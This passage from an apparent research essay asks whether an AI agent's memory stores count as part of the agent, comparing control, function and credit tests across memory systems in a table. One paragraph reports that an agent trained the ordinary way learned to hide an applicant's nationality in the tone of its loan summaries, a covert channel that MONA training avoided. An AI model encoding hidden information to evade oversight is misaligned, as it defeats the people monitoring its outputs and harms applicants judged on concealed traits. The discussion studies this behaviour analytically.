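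Their last experiment fits the word "memory" better. The agent left a slowly fading trail as it moved. Agents with the trail again earned more reward at nearly every capacity, but the evidence was weaker. The difference was significant by the researchers' standard at 256 weights but not at 400. The agent received no specific reward for leaving or following a trail, so Martin and colleagues call the effect *unintentional memory*.

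The credit definition excludes the drawn path, since the agent never writes it, but probably includes the trail. Q-learning credits each move for the rewards that follow, and each move also extends the trail. If the trail helps the agent find the goal later, Q-learning can credit some of that benefit to the moves that extended it. The trail would then be a store that belongs to the agent, even though the agent never set out to create it.

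The experiment doesn't show whether this credit changed how the agent moved. A useful comparison would swap trails among several copies of the agent, as context swapping does with environments. Each copy would read a trail that another copy had left, and its moves would get no credit for the trail they made. If performance fell, the agents had probably learned to leave useful trails, but if it stayed the same, they had only learned to read them.

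### The verdicts side by side

The table below applies the three tests to the main memory systems. The control entries show whether the agent can choose what to write, and the function entries show whether it relies on the store as Otto relies on his notebook. Some function entries are judgment calls because Clark and Chalmers' features come in degrees.

| Store | Control | Function | Credit for writes |
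|---|---|---|---|
| Memory bit of the cart | Yes | Yes | Yes, by reward |
| Matrix of a Neural Turing Machine | Yes | Yes | Yes, by gradient |
| Cache of a Memorizing Transformer | No, every token adds an entry | Yes | No, but nearby reads train the same weights |
| Rows of MERLIN | No, every step adds a row | Yes | Only through predictions of reward |
| Document collection of RAG | No | Partly | No |
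| Fast weights in end-to-end test-time training | No, a fixed rule updates them | Partly, they lose exact details | Yes, by gradient |
| Notes of Mem0 and A-MEM | Yes | Yes | No |
| Notes of Memory-R1 | Yes | Yes | For one operation at a time |
| Notes of Mem-α and Memory-R2 | Yes | Yes | Yes, by reward |
| Loan summary under ordinary training | Yes | Yes | Yes, by reward |
| Loan summary under MONA | Yes | Yes | No |
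| Box in front of the camera, ordinary training | Partly | No | Yes, by reward |
| Light switch under DIAL | Yes | Yes, for the team | Yes, by gradient |
| Light switch under RIAL | Yes | Yes, for the team | Yes, by reward |
| Path drawn by the designers | No | Partly | No, the agent never writes |
| Trail left by the agent | Partly | Partly | Probably, by reward |

Control over memory and credit assignment can each occur without the other. The model behind Mem0 can write anything to memory but gets no credit for what it writes. A model with end-to-end test-time training can't choose its updates, but every later prediction in a training sequence helps shape them.

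The two loan summaries in the table differ only under credit. The same model writes the same kind of text for the same later decision, so control and function give no reason to expect a difference. Yet the agent with ordinary training learned to hide the applicant's nationality in the tone of its summaries, and the agent trained with MONA didn't. Similarly, the accuracy of GradMem, which isn't in the table, collapsed when its designers removed only the gradient through the write. Credit made the difference in both cases, but it would be odd to say that it changed which objects made up the agent.

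### A boundary relative to training

These cases better fit the weaker claim that a particular training process credits writes to a store for results up to a particular delay than the claim that the store is inside or outside the agent. The same store can have several such boundaries. For example, Memory-R2's local reward credits a write for results within one session, and its global reward credits it for results across the whole conversation.

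Whether a memory store is inside the agent's boundary has to be answered separately for reads and writes, because training may reach only one of them. Gradients train the queries of a Memorizing Transformer but not the entries those queries retrieve. In Memory-R2, reward trains the components that write to memory, while the model that answers the questions stays fixed.

We can use the weaker claim to predict what training will push an agent to write. If credit from later answers reaches the notes, we should expect them to become more useful for such answers, including in ways the designers don't want. Otherwise, we should expect the notes to reflect whatever else shaped the writer, such as imitation, an immediate penalty or the original model's tendencies.

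The limits of credit assignment predict where training applies pressure, but the trained agent may do something else. Carlsmith points out that a model rewarded for the gold coins it collects in ten minutes could learn to pursue gold coins over all time. Outer-loop selection can also favor effects that the inner training process never credits. Carlsmith therefore warns against assuming we know a training process's incentivized episode before studying the process in detail and, ideally, running experiments.

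The point where credit assignment stops has no special authority in defining what an agent is. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue that we can attribute agency to a system only relative to a *reference frame*. A frame specifies where the system's boundary lies, which causal variables matter, what counts as pursuing a goal and what counts as adapting. They borrow Niels Bohr's example of a person holding a stick, which we might count as part of the person or part of the world, depending on what the person is doing.

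Their argument is philosophical, and they leave a formal proof to later work. They also leave open how to choose a frame. One option, which they trace to the philosopher Daniel Dennett, is to prefer the frame that best helps us explain and predict the system, in which case the right boundary would depend on what we want to know.

Credit is the right test of where an agent ends when the question is what training will teach it to write to memory, but control is more useful for setting up a learning problem. Sutton and Barto say that the boundary can be in different places for different purposes, and that in practice it follows from the choice of states, actions and rewards. One robot can contain several agents, and one agent's decisions can be part of the situation another faces. Gupta (2024), in *The Agent-Environment Boundary*, adds that the line between actions and observations can shift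 as an agent gains control and understanding of its environment.

We need the functional test to find out what an agent would lose if someone deleted its notes. Clark and Chalmers suggest that interfering with a person's surroundings may sometimes have the same moral significance as interfering with the person. They were writing about people like Otto, but the practical part of their point also applies to software. Credit assignment never reached the notes of a chatbot that runs on Mem0, but deleting the file would still make the chatbot forget its user's allergy.
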